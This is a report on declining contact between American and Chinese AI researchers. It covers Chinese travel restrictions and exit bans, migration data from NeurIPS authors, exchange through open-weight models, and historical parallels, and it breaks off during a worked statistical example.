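When NeurIPS publishes its list of accepted papers, it will be possible to count them by affiliation. A sharp fall in the Chinese share would suggest that the boycott had some effect, while a steady share would show that most Chinese authors ignored it or decided the apology was enough. The count won't show how many of them travel to Sydney for the conference, which opens on 6 December. Some will need permission to leave China as well as an accepted paper and an Australian visa.

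## What keeps AI researchers from leaving China or visiting it?

The Chinese government can advise an AI researcher not to travel, require her to get official approval before each trip, or place her under an exit ban. Only exit bans have a clear basis in published law. Nearly everything known about the advice and the approvals comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists.

| Limit | Who | Effect | Evidence |
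|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, reported in February 2025 | Leading AI founders and researchers | They can go, but must report the trip | One newspaper's unnamed sources, with partial support from Bloomberg |
| Withheld passports, reported in March 2025 | Some research staff at DeepSeek | They need their employer's permission | One publication, citing three unnamed people |
| Travel approval, reported in May 2026 | Selected people at private AI firms | They need official permission | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
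| Travel approval for relatives, reported in September 2026 | Some spouses and children | They need official permission | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
| Exit ban for technology offences, in force since 15 September 2026 | Chinese citizens who break certain rules | They can't leave | Published regulation |

### Advice to avoid the United States

On 28 February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. According to a summary in the Taipei Times, officials discouraged executives from visiting America and its allies unless absolutely necessary. Those who went had to report their plans before leaving and tell the authorities what they had done and whom they had met when they returned. Researchers could still attend American conferences, but they might talk less freely there if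 they had to account for their conversations afterwards.

The most specific evidence is a newspaper report that the founder of a major Chinese AI start-up cancelled a US trip in 2024 on instructions from Beijing. The newspaper also reported that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris, but he could have had many reasons. Bloomberg's sources later supported part of the account, saying that some engineers at private firms had for some time been required to report foreign trips, though they did not necessarily need permission.

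### The passports at DeepSeek

In March 2025 Osawa and Liu, in *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*, reported for the technology news site The Information that company executives had forbidden some DeepSeek employees who develop AI models to travel abroad freely, citing three people familiar with the company. NDTV's *DeepSeek asks staff not to leave China, takes away passports* cites The Information as also reporting that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key staff. The Information's story describes a company measure, though some news reports claimed that the Chinese government had confiscated the passports of DeepSeek's employees.

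Other outlets gave the government a larger role as they repeated the story. Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* first says that the government took the passports, then a few lines later that High-Flyer did. Officials may have been behind the measure, but The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* notes that this is unconfirmed and that the number of people affected is unclear. DeepSeek had only about 130 employees at the time. The story is credible, but it depends on a single publication.

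The law distinguishes between travel restrictions imposed by a company and those imposed by the government. In a passage on public officials, *841 号令深度解读* (宋 and 管, 2026), by two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explains that a missing approval or a passport held by an employer is usually an internal matter. Border officers enforce an exit ban only after a competent authority has made a formal decision and notified them. An employee whose employer holds her passport still can't board the plane, but she has no official decision to appeal.

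### Travel approval for selected people

By 2026 officials had gone beyond advice. In May, The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* carried a Bloomberg report that government agencies had begun to require certain people at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, including start-up founders, researchers and executives, to get approval for foreign trips.

Chinese authorities had long restricted travel by prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and managers of state firms, but extending the restrictions to private companies was new. According to Bloomberg's sources, officials also began assessing each person's importance to the country, instead of relying only on seniority or employer. In principle, an engineer who knows how to keep a very large training run stable could need approval to travel while her manager does not.

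In a second report, on 28 September, Bloomberg said that some relatives now need approval too. The requirement covers the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' summary of the report, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Officials had already notified several people and planned to add more names over time. Bloomberg's sources did not know whether the requirement applied to the families of everyone on the list.

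Rush Doshi, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found the extension shocking, partly because, as far as he knew, China had never included families before, according to HK01's *中美AI競賽｜人才「保衛戰」燒向家人？*. But Bloomberg reported that the older restrictions on scientists and state executives also affected their families. The change is that families of people in the private sector now face similar limits.

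The two Bloomberg reports are detailed and consistent with each other, but they come from the same news organisation and may share sources. China's industry ministry did not respond to questions about either. Without a published text, nobody outside the government can check who needs approval, which office grants it or whether a person can appeal.

### What the published regulation adds

The State Council, China's cabinet, has issued formal rules on leaving and entering the country. It approved them on 29 June 2026, and Premier Li Qiang signed them on 22 July, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). Many of the rules concern other matters, such as false documents and visa agencies. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) describes their aims as standardising border procedures, protecting travellers' rights, and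 safeguarding sovereignty, security and development interests.

The regulation does not contain the approval system that Bloomberg described. 宋 and 管 say that it creates no general requirement to seek permission to leave China, and that officials can't bar someone from leaving under the new technology provision merely because of their job or employer. Under travel approval, by contrast, officials select people for what they know, whether or not they have done anything wrong.

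Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* gives three grounds for an exit ban. Sinocism (2026) published the Chinese text next to an English translation.

| Ground | Who decides | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | 6 months to 3 years after the penalty |
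| Unlawful acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department, or a provincial government after a check by an embassy or similar body | 6 months to 3 years after the person's return |
| Breaches of rules such as those on export control and technology trade that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | Not stated |

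Under the Chinese wording, the technology ground applies only if a citizen has broken a rule and the breach may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Some foreign accounts describe it more broadly. The Taiwanese political scientist 蔡 (2026), in *強化國境安全*, connects the two conditions with "or". CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), an analysis by a Japanese trade-control body, treats the article as a basis for bans even where nobody has broken a specific law.

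An engineer who has followed every rule therefore falls outside the technology ground, however valuable her knowledge is. But Article 12 of the exit and entry law, which is older and broader, still lets State Council departments bar any citizen from leaving who may endanger national security and interests. The legislature passed that law in 2012, and CECC's *Exit and Entry Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012) gives July 2013 as its effective date. CISTEC's broad reading thus fits the 2012 law better than the new article. The regulation adds an explicit technology ground and a named role for the commerce ministry.

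The regulation does not define "industrial security" or "technological security" in the technology ground, and "may endanger" could be a very low threshold. The Chinese text lists export control and technology trade rules only as examples, so breaches of other rules might also count. For document fraud, officials must first have punished the person with administrative detention, but the technology ground mentions no earlier penalty or conviction, so it is unclear who has to establish the breach and with how much proof. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (AFP, The New Indian Express, 2026) that outsiders will learn how China applies the rules only once there are cases.

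The new article also sets no time limit on exit bans, and older practice suggests that a ban could run through a series of shorter orders. The Shandong High People's Court's *关于调整限制出境相关工作的补充通知* (2019) set a usual maximum of three months for each border-control order, and one year for suspects in grave state-security cases. The notice governed only Shandong courts, and it is uncertain how ministries will handle bans under the new article.

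A researcher banned from leaving may not learn why. Under Article 6, the authority must normally tell her in writing the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and how she can challenge the decision. It can withhold this information if disclosure could affect national security or a criminal investigation, and officials could easily invoke that exception in a case about AI technology. Border officers pass on only what the deciding authority has told them to, so she might find out about the ban at the airport without being told anything specific she could contest.

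The regulation could also make companies more cautious about travel by employees who are under no ban. 宋 and 管 advise firms to check what an employee will disclose abroad, whom they will meet, and whether a device, a cloud drive or a spoken explanation could transfer controlled technology. They single out AI developers as a group to watch, and recommend a review before anyone takes part in joint research. A careful employer may prefer to send nobody to a conference, because it can check a poster before the trip but not the answers the presenter will give to questions.

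### The Manus founders

The best-documented exit bans in Chinese AI are those on two founders of Manus, a company that makes AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks without constant direction). Manus began in China and moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying the company for about $2 billion. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would check whether the sale complied with Chinese law on export control, technology trade and overseas investment.

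In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned Manus founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave China. The authorities had not brought charges. The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China* attributes this account to the Financial Times, which cited three people.

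The evidence for the bans is good but unofficial. When a reporter asked about them, a foreign ministry spokesman said he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026).

In April, Beijing ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus. In May, Browne's *What China's biggest entrepreneurs don't get* (2026) called the two founders "essentially hostages" while Meta's lawyers worked out how to separate the companies. Browne argues that officials thought Xiao had changed sides by moving to Singapore, dismissing his staff in China and selling technology developed there to an American company. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reported in August that the sale was off. Former shareholders, including Tencent, bought the company back for $2 billion, and the founders took charge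 again on 1 September, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). Their return does not show that they are free to travel.

The bans came almost six months before the new regulation took effect, so officials must have relied on an existing power, probably Article 12 of the 2012 law. CISTEC connects the case to Article 4 of the new regulation. The two areas of law that article names, export control and technology trade, were among the three that the commerce ministry was checking.

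Xiao and Ji are company founders who have not been accused of a crime, and their case arose from a sale rather than a conference or a joint paper. It may still worry Chinese researchers who work abroad, because the two men were based in Singapore and were prevented from leaving China only after they went to Beijing. A Chinese citizen who works at an American AI company is subject to the same laws when she returns to China to visit her parents or give a talk at her old university. If she stays away for that reason, Chinese laboratories lose contact with someone who has firsthand knowledge of American ones.

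### Why officials limit travel, and what it costs

The reports give several motives. One is concern that researchers may reveal confidential information, which would explain why officials ask them to account for their meetings. Another is concern that a foreign government may detain them. The Wall Street Journal's sources compared this risk to the case of Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive whom Canadian police arrested in December 2018 at the request of the United States. She could not return to China until September 2021. Concern about detention fits the advice against visiting both the United States and its allies.

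Officials also fear losing technology and people to foreign companies. In the question-and-answer session on the new regulation, they said some citizens had illegally transferred technology overseas after leaving, according to a rough machine translation on the brokerage site Webull. The Manus sale increased these fears, but the February 2025 advice came ten months before the sale. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) reports no evidence that the sale directly caused the travel limits.

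Fear of emigration may also explain why officials included relatives, though Bloomberg's sources gave no reason. HK01 cites Microsoft, which in 2024 offered 1,000 of its top engineers in China transfers to the United States and three other Western countries. Only about a third accepted. Many senior engineers instead left for Chinese universities and companies, where they could do advanced research and stay near their families. If relatives matter that much, officials may be more confident that a researcher will return from a conference when her husband and children need separate permission to leave.

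The limits may drive away some of the people they are meant to keep. Ambitious engineers now have a reason to go abroad early in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to put on the list. Companies have a similar incentive. Yang and Osawa reported in *China's Probe of Meta's Manus Purchase Sends Startups Scrambling* that some Chinese AI start-ups considered leaving the country or moving part of their work to Singapore during the Manus investigation. Companies that stay may find it harder to recruit people who want international careers.

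Migration figures do not yet show whether this is happening, because they predate the approvals reported in 2026. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank cited by HK01, found that 69% of AI researchers with a first degree from a Chinese university worked in China in 2025, up from 57% in 2022. China still had a net loss of 1,729 top AI researchers in 2025, while the United States had a net gain of 2,145. Carnegie suggests that more graduates stay because China's AI industry offers them better jobs and stricter American visa rules make it harder to leave.

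### How many people need permission?

Nobody outside the government knows how many AI researchers need travel approval. The reports describe selected people, so the number could be a few dozen or several thousand. Doctoral students, who present many of the posters at conferences, are less likely to need approval than founders or leading engineers. If few people need it, the rule could keep those who know most about unpublished work from traveling while barely changing the number of Chinese visitors.

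The refusal rate is also unknown, and approval might be slow even if officials rarely refuse. Suppose 100 researchers in China ask to attend a conference in the United States, Chinese officials approve 80 in time, and 70% of those 80 get an American visa in time. Only 56 can go, so the two procedures together stop 44 of the 100 trips, even though each government could describe its own as lenient.

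Conference visits might be treated more leniently than job interviews or business meetings because the researcher presents work that is already public, or more strictly because rival companies recruit at conferences. None of the reports settles this. The uncertainty alone can change who travels, because a NeurIPS team that has to choose its presenter in advance may avoid a member who needs approval. CAST's refusal to fund the trip is a separate obstacle.

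### Americans going to China

Far fewer Americans go to China for long stays than Chinese go to the United States. In 2023 the United States had about 265 Chinese graduate students, across all subjects, for every American student in China. Neither government publishes counts of AI researchers who visit the other country's laboratories, so a visit by an American usually becomes known only if the visitor or the host mentions it.

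China is trying to attract foreign researchers while it limits the movement of its own. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa, which makes it easier for young foreigners in science and technology to enter and stay, according to HK01. An American invited by a Chinese university may therefore be able to visit China more easily than the host could visit the United States.

Some Americans worry more about being allowed to leave China. Article 4 of the new regulation applies only to Chinese citizens, but Article 28 of the 2012 law lets officials stop foreigners from leaving too, for instance if they are suspects in a criminal case. CISTEC thinks this could apply to a foreigner who breaks Chinese export-control rules. A visiting engineer might break them unknowingly if a Chinese colleague gave him technical material that needed a licence.

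Chinese authorities detained Min Zin, an American political analyst, in Yunnan province on 3 June 2026. The US government considers the detention improper. China says he is suspected of breaking its law, according to The New Indian Express. He does not work on AI, and a single detention is weak evidence about the risk to someone who spends a week at a Beijing laboratory. But universities and companies deciding whether to let staff travel may give more weight to a rare, severe outcome than to the benefit of one visit.

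In November 2024 the US State Department lowered its warning for mainland China from "reconsider travel" to "exercise increased caution", while continuing to warn of exit bans. The renewed science agreement includes a clause against exit bans, but the agreement now covers only government-to-government work, so the clause may not protect a professor who visits a university or an AI company at its invitation.

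Visiting China is more complicated for Americans who were born there, including many of the researchers with the closest ties to Chinese laboratories. China does not recognise dual nationality, and a Chinese citizen who settles abroad and takes another nationality automatically loses the Chinese one. 宋 and 管 warn that officials may question former citizens who never cancelled their household registration or who still use Chinese identity documents.

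The new regulation also lets border and visa officials demand documents and electronic data when they check a traveller's identity and reasons for the trip, and Article 3 obliges the traveller to cooperate. An American AI company therefore has reason to forbid staff to take work laptops that hold unpublished code. The regulation also makes the Chinese host responsible for the truth of the invitation letter, which may discourage visits without a fixed programme.

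American funders and employers also set limits. The National Science Foundation's new ban would presumably stop researchers from using its grants to visit a listed Chinese institution. The ban does not forbid privately funded trips, but the caution that Ren Mengye described may keep some people away from permitted events too.

Companies have also reduced contact between their researchers in China and those abroad. Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing has trained Chinese AI specialists since the 1990s, and its former staff include senior people at DeepSeek. As the United States tightened export controls on chips and AI models, Microsoft's engineers in China lost access to some advanced technology. According to a Reuters investigation cited by HK01, Microsoft considered closing the laboratory but decided instead to move some of its best people abroad, and opened laboratories in Vancouver,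 Singapore and Tokyo. The engineers who moved can work more closely with American colleagues but no longer share an office with those who stayed.

Chinese researchers who need approval to go abroad may now find it easiest to meet American colleagues in China. Bloomberg's reports mention permission for foreign travel but not for meetings inside the country. An American who spends a week in Beijing could talk to a dozen people who would each need Chinese approval and an American visa to travel to California.

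## Which links between the two research communities remain?

American and Chinese AI researchers still read each other's papers and build on each other's models, and many studied at the same universities. The Wire China describes the two countries as splitting into separate camps, while Jeffrey Ding, who follows Chinese AI at George Washington University, calls their AI communities "inextricably enmeshed" in WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think*. Each description is accurate for some of the links. Published work still passes easily between the countries, but tacit knowledge spreads only through people, and most of those who carry it moved before the recent restrictions.

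### Where AI researchers work

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published by its China centre in September 2026, is the largest recent study of where leading AI researchers work. It covers 10,280 authors of papers at NeurIPS 2025. Of these, 41% worked in China, up from 27% in 2022, and 34% worked in the United States, down from 46%.

Part of the change comes from a shift in who writes NeurIPS papers. The study uses the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to origin. The share of authors with a Chinese first degree rose from 46% to 57%, and they became more likely to work in China. Yet the share of researchers working in the United States who have a Chinese first degree also rose, by four percentage points.

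Both can be true despite the apparent contradiction, as more detailed figures from the study show. The South Korean newspaper 세계일보 reported these figures in *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상*. The third and fifth rows of this table follow from the others.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors with a Chinese first degree, as a share of all authors | 46% | 57% |
| Share of those authors who work in the US | 32% | 21% |
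| Authors with a Chinese first degree who work in the US, as a share of all authors | 15% | 12% |
| All authors who work in the US, as a share of all authors | 46% | 34% |
| Share of US-based authors with a Chinese first degree | 32% | 36% |

The share of all authors who are Chinese graduates in the United States fell by about a sixth, while the share who are other authors there fell by nearly a third. Chinese graduates therefore make up a larger part of the American group than before. Even so, the number of these graduates has probably grown, because the number of papers NeurIPS accepted rose by 18% from 2024 to 2025 alone.

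The four-point rise in the share of Chinese graduates among top researchers at US organisations is less certain than the shift towards China. KrASIA cites a 2022 figure of 38% from the Paulson Institute, whose think tank ran the earlier editions of the study, and if that is the starting point, the share fell slightly. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, also give different totals for 2022, with 42% of authors at US institutions and 28% at Chinese ones. Measured from those totals, China still gains 13 points and the United States loses 8.

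The 2022 edition used a small random sample, while the new one used AI tools to trace as many careers as possible and covered 40% of all authors. Authors with a public CV may differ from the rest, for instance by being more interested in working abroad.

Movement between the two countries is still very uneven. For every person with an American first degree who works in China, 30 people with a Chinese first degree work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. That implies that only about 40 of the 4,174 authors in China, or 1%, have an American first degree. Many more may have American doctorates, which this measure doesn't count.

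### Why the migration figures lag behind the rules

Most Chinese researchers who have settled in the United States seem to stay. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up 100 authors from NeurIPS 2019 who had a Chinese first degree and were then at US institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With only 100 people, the true share who stayed could easily be anywhere from 79% to 92%, but even 79% would be high for a period that included the China Initiative and the pandemic.

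But the people in that sample had all reached the United States by 2019. The number of researchers living in a country changes slowly even if arrivals drop sharply. Suppose 1,000 Chinese-educated AI researchers work in the United States, 120 arrive each year and 40 leave. If new rules cut arrivals to 60, the total still grows to 1,020 after a year.

The effects of visa and travel restrictions appear in NeurIPS papers after a further delay. A student who couldn't get a visa in the summer of 2025 would probably not publish at the conference until 2026 or later, and would not finish a doctorate until about 2030. The four-year limit on student stays and China's travel approvals for company researchers are even more recent. None of these measures can explain much of a shift between 2022 and 2025.

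The Carnegie study attributes some of the shift to an older visa rule, the 2020 proclamation on graduate students. It also cites better jobs in China. Damien Ma, who wrote the study with Binyi Yang, said in an interview that pay in China had come fairly close to Silicon Valley levels. A graduate with such an offer might stay in China even if an American visa were easy to get, so the share who stay can't be used to measure the effect of the rules.

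The 69% figure for Chinese graduates working in China also combines people who never left with people who came back. Someone who returns from a Californian laboratory has seen how it works and still has friends there. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu* reports a separate analysis of NeurIPS authors by The Economist, which found that the share who stayed in China to study and do research rose from 30% in 2019 to 68% in 2025, while the share returning from abroad rose from 12% to 28%. The rise in people staying reduces the number of Chinese researchers who know American laboratories, while the rise in people returning brings more of that knowledge back to China.

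DeepSeek has benefited from such returns without depending on them. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, studied the 356 researchers credited on the company's seven main papers and found that over half had never worked or studied outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States returned to China, and the length of their stay did little to predict whether they returned. Fortune (2026) reports that about a quarter of the 223 DeepSeek authors in Hoover's earlier study had studied at US institutions. In that study, Hoover called the result a "one-way knowledge transfer" in China's favour.

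American companies hire many Chinese researchers. Half the staff of Meta's new superintelligence laboratory are Chinese, VnEconomy reports, and about 15% of the team behind OpenAI's GPT-5 have a Chinese degree. But most people who leave China after a first degree have never worked at a leading Chinese AI company, so they can't tell their American employers how the leading Chinese companies train their models.

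Researchers can still ask former classmates in the other country. Katherine Gorman, a spokesperson for NeurIPS, told WIRED that students and advisers often keep working together long after the student has left. These friendships may well be the most durable link between the two communities, since friends can email each other without government approval. However, a classmate at a Chinese AI company may have become more careful about what she writes. A friend who has left China also becomes less familiar with the country each year. Someone who left Beijing in 2015 knows the people who now run its laboratories, but has not seen those laboratories at work.

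### Exchange without meeting

AI researchers in the two countries can still use each other's work without meeting. They usually post their papers online as preprints, before or during peer review, so a reader in Shanghai can see a result from Seattle the same day. Many also publish their code. Companies that release open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so outsiders can run the models on their own machines, test them and train them further for new tasks.

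Researchers in each country still use AI models and designs from the other, according to WIRED's analysis of papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. Meta's Llama models were a key element in 106 papers with authors at Chinese institutions, and Alibaba's Qwen models appeared in 63 papers with authors at American ones. The transformer, a Google design that underlies nearly all large language models, featured in 292 papers with Chinese authors.

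All three figures are rough, because they come from the same AI-assisted search as WIRED's count of joint papers, though the reporter checked as many results by hand as he could. The count for the transformer is surely too low, because many authors use the design without mentioning it. The counts may also include some of the 141 joint papers, in which a Chinese author could have started using Llama because an American co-author suggested it. The gap between 106 and 63 does not show that China relies more on American models than the US does on Chinese ones, because that comparison would also require knowing how many papers each country had and how many of them used a domestic model.

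The papers also date from a time when Llama was a more obvious choice. Chinese companies now publish many of the strongest open-weight models. According to the Carnegie study, American laboratories have repeatedly released the most capable model, only for a Chinese open-weight model to come close to it soon afterward. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their leading models but don't let customers download them. Sheehan and Zhuang report that many American start-ups now build on Qwen or on Kimi, a model family from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, because these models perform well for the price. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and was one of the ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample.

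By January 2026 the Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads, according to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026). This is a poor measure of the number of users, since one company's servers may download the same model thousands of times. It does show that the two countries exchange models on a very large scale, and the United States may now receive more models from China than it sends.

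Chinese companies could stop publishing if it no longer suited them. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that open models help China spread AI cheaply through factories, logistics and robotics. If so, companies have a reason to keep releasing them whatever happens between the two governments. But that reason has little to do with scientific exchange, and it would disappear if a company decided it could earn more from a closed model.

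The US government has also begun to limit the use of Chinese models. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and services from their systems, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). Microsoft still offers DeepSeek's R1 model to its cloud customers. The order doesn't apply to universities or private companies, where most American AI researchers work, so its direct effect on research is probably small.

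When a developer releases a model's parameters, outsiders can measure what the model can do, but they learn little about the data or the failed attempts behind it. DeepSeek also publishes papers on its models, most recently on V3.2 in December 2025 and V4 in April 2026. These papers can explain the design and the training method, but DeepSeek chooses what to leave out, and the number of papers doesn't indicate how complete they are. The Hoover Institution used the papers' author lists to work out where DeepSeek's researchers had trained, without needing to interview anyone at the company.

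### The laser that nobody could build from the paper

Researchers who study science have long asked whether written exchange can replace contact. The best-known evidence comes from *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a study of physicists trying to copy a laser. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced that it could run a gas laser at atmospheric pressure, which others had failed to do. In the summer of 1971 Harry Collins, a British sociologist, found seven British laboratories that had built such a laser or were trying to.

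He found them by asking each laboratory to name others. To check for any he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations, but found none. He interviewed people at all seven laboratories and later at five in North America. The laser was a good test case because it was easy to tell whether it worked.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or phoned a laboratory that already had one, or had taken on someone who had worked there. Four of the 12 main transfers of information he traced involved a person moving for a long time. A later article gave scale drawings and the makers' part numbers, but one American group began by phoning the people who wrote it to ask whether the tolerances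 were correct.

The inventors often didn't know which details were important. One group's laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that physicists at the time thought insignificant. Another laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group tried this and found it impossible. Meanwhile, a second group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape and a third had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought the groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to one another.

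Laboratories kept other details secret because they were rivals. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory admitted that its articles always proved it had built the device but never gave enough detail for anyone else to build one. Visiting in person did not always help, because some hosts answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing, and visitors rarely knew what to ask. A conversation at a NeurIPS poster between employees of competing companies is probably much like this. Losing such a meeting therefore does less harm than losing a student who would have spent five years in the laboratory.

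Seven laboratories and one device are a narrow basis for a general rule, and Collins didn't claim that it was impossible to build the laser from publications. One British and one French laboratory developed a more advanced version within about six months of the Canadians. People with enough skill and time can reinvent what they haven't learned.

### When international science broke apart

A much larger case is the split in science after 1914. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examines how it affected researchers on both sides. The war divided scientists into an Allied camp and a Central one led by Germany. Afterwards the Allies boycotted their former enemies, barring Germans from all international conferences in 1919 and from about half as late as 1925. Journals also took longer to arrive. Stamps in Harvard's library show that a German chemistry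 journal took about 26 days to get there before the war, about 500 in 1917 and still about 100 in the early 1920s.

Iaria and colleagues collected papers from 160 leading journals for 1900 to 1930. After 1914, the share of citations to recent work from the opposing camp fell by about 85% relative to citations of work from home. Most scientists probably didn't know about the enemy's new research. If they had been refusing to cite an enemy, they should also have stopped citing the enemy's older papers, but citations to prewar work did not fall in the same way.

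To see whether this hurt their own work, the study compared scientists who had relied on leading research from the other camp, such as American biochemists, with those who had relied on leading research from home, such as American biologists. The results imply that after 1914 the biochemists published about 30% fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had kept pace with the biologists'. The loss was at least twice as large for scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. It remained when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, many of whom had gone to work on weapons, and deaths among scientists did not explain it.

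These scientists lost access to journals and meetings at the same time, so the 30% figure doesn't isolate the damage from losing meetings. The early 1920s are the closest parallel to the present, because journals were arriving by then but many conferences still excluded Germans. Even then, an American chemist waited more than three months for a German paper, while an AI researcher now waits less than a day.

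Papers now circulate quickly, which removes the main cause of the damage after 1914, when scientists didn't know what the other side had found. Researchers still have to choose what to read, and Iaria and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to access today is finding the best work among millions of new papers. A friend in Beijing can help by mentioning which of the month's results people there have managed to reproduce.

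Released code and parameters make an even bigger difference. A physicist who copied the laser had to make new electrodes and might get them slightly wrong, but a researcher who downloads Qwen gets exactly the parameters that Alibaba released and can run the model that afternoon. The researcher can also use the model in experiments, measure its performance and may learn a good deal by examining how it works, but still won't know what Alibaba tried first or how to make a better model.

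Most academic AI research adapts or tests existing models, so downloading them is enough. For the few companies that train very large models from scratch, written exchange is a much weaker substitute for direct contact. Outsiders can rarely afford to repeat such a training run to find out which details of the method were important, so advice from someone who has done one is very valuable.

Since 2018, losing American co-authors seems to have hurt Chinese researchers more than reading fewer American papers did. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues used data on more than 350,000 AI scientists to reach the conclusion in their paper's title, *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*. This doesn't prove that collaboration caused the higher impact, since the best researchers may also find partners abroad most easily.

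### What still travels

| Information | How it crosses now | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods and test scores | Preprints, within a day | Authors leave out most failures |
| What an open-weight model can do | Anyone can download and test it | The parameters don't explain how the developer made them |
| Skill in training large models | People who change country or employer | Mostly moves from the US to China, and goes out of date |
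| Failed attempts, and doubts about published results | Private conversation | Fewer meetings, and more caution when people do meet |
| Unpublished methods of leading companies | Hardly at all | Company secrecy and limits on who can move |

The links in the first two rows would survive even if all joint papers and visits stopped. Chinese and American students would still learn the same methods from the same preprints, so the two communities are unlikely to drift as far apart as scientists in warring countries did after 1914.

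The link in the third row depends on people who trained under the old rules, and their number is shrinking. A Chinese researcher who went home in 2023 can describe an American laboratory as it was that year. By 2033 her knowledge will be ten years old, and if fewer students leave China, fewer people will know anything more recent. Very few Americans have ever worked in a Chinese laboratory, so they have even less of this kind of knowledge to lose.

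Company secrecy affects researchers everywhere, so it doesn't by itself separate the two countries. Google published the transformer in full, and researchers in Beijing and Boston could use it equally. When an American company now keeps a training method private, competitors in San Francisco can still try to hire the engineer who developed it. A company in Beijing can do that only if the engineer is willing to move to China. An American company has even less chance of learning how DeepSeek trains its models if the people who could explain it need permission to travel.

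## Does less contact make each side misjudge the other's capabilities?

Less contact probably does little harm to American estimates of what Chinese AI models can do, because anyone can download many of the leading ones and test them. It does more harm to estimates of what tests can't measure, such as unreleased models, computing power, failed projects and plans. Chinese analysts have a harder job, since American companies don't let outsiders download their strongest models.

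### How lost contact could feed a race

The argument that lost contact is dangerous has four steps:

1. Researchers who meet learn things that papers leave out.
2. When they stop meeting, each government becomes less certain how advanced the other side is.
3. Planners who are uncertain prepare for something close to the worst case.
4. Their precautions include secrecy, which leaves the other government less certain in turn.

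There is good evidence that researchers learn things from conversation that papers leave out. No group in Collins's study built a working laser from written sources alone. But those physicists wanted to copy a machine, while an intelligence analyst mostly needs to know whether the rival has one and how well it works, which may take much less information.

It is simple statistics that an estimate becomes less certain when a source disappears, provided the source was honest and added something new.

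According to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, American intelligence analysts during the Cold War sometimes hedged their estimates towards the most plausible worst case. They thought this prudent because an underestimate could end in disaster, but the choice between planning for the most likely threat and planning for the most dangerous one belonged to policymakers.

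The idea that precautions lead to secrecy, which leads to further precautions, has the least support. China's travel limits on AI staff fit this idea, since one reported motive is fear that staff will reveal confidential information. But the reports don't show that uncertainty about American laboratories led to the limits. Companies would also keep secrets from their competitors even if each government knew exactly how advanced the other country was.

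### A worked example

Suppose an American analyst wants to estimate how advanced a Chinese laboratory is, measured in months of progress. Her starting guess has a standard deviation of 6 months, meaning there is about a two-in-three chance that it is within 6 months of the truth. Papers and test results give her a second estimate with an error of 4 months, and conversations with Chinese researchers give her a third with an error of 3 months.

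If the errors are independent and normally distributed, she should weight each estimate by its inverse variance, which is one divided by the square of its error, so that more precise estimates count for more. The variance of the combined estimate is one divided by the sum of the inverse variances.

| | Without contact | With contact |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of inverse variances | 1/36 + 1/16 = 0.090 | 1/36 + 1/16 + 1/9 = 0.201 |
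| Standard deviation | 3.3 months | 2.2 months |
| Margin for the 95th percentile | 5.5 months | 3.7 months |

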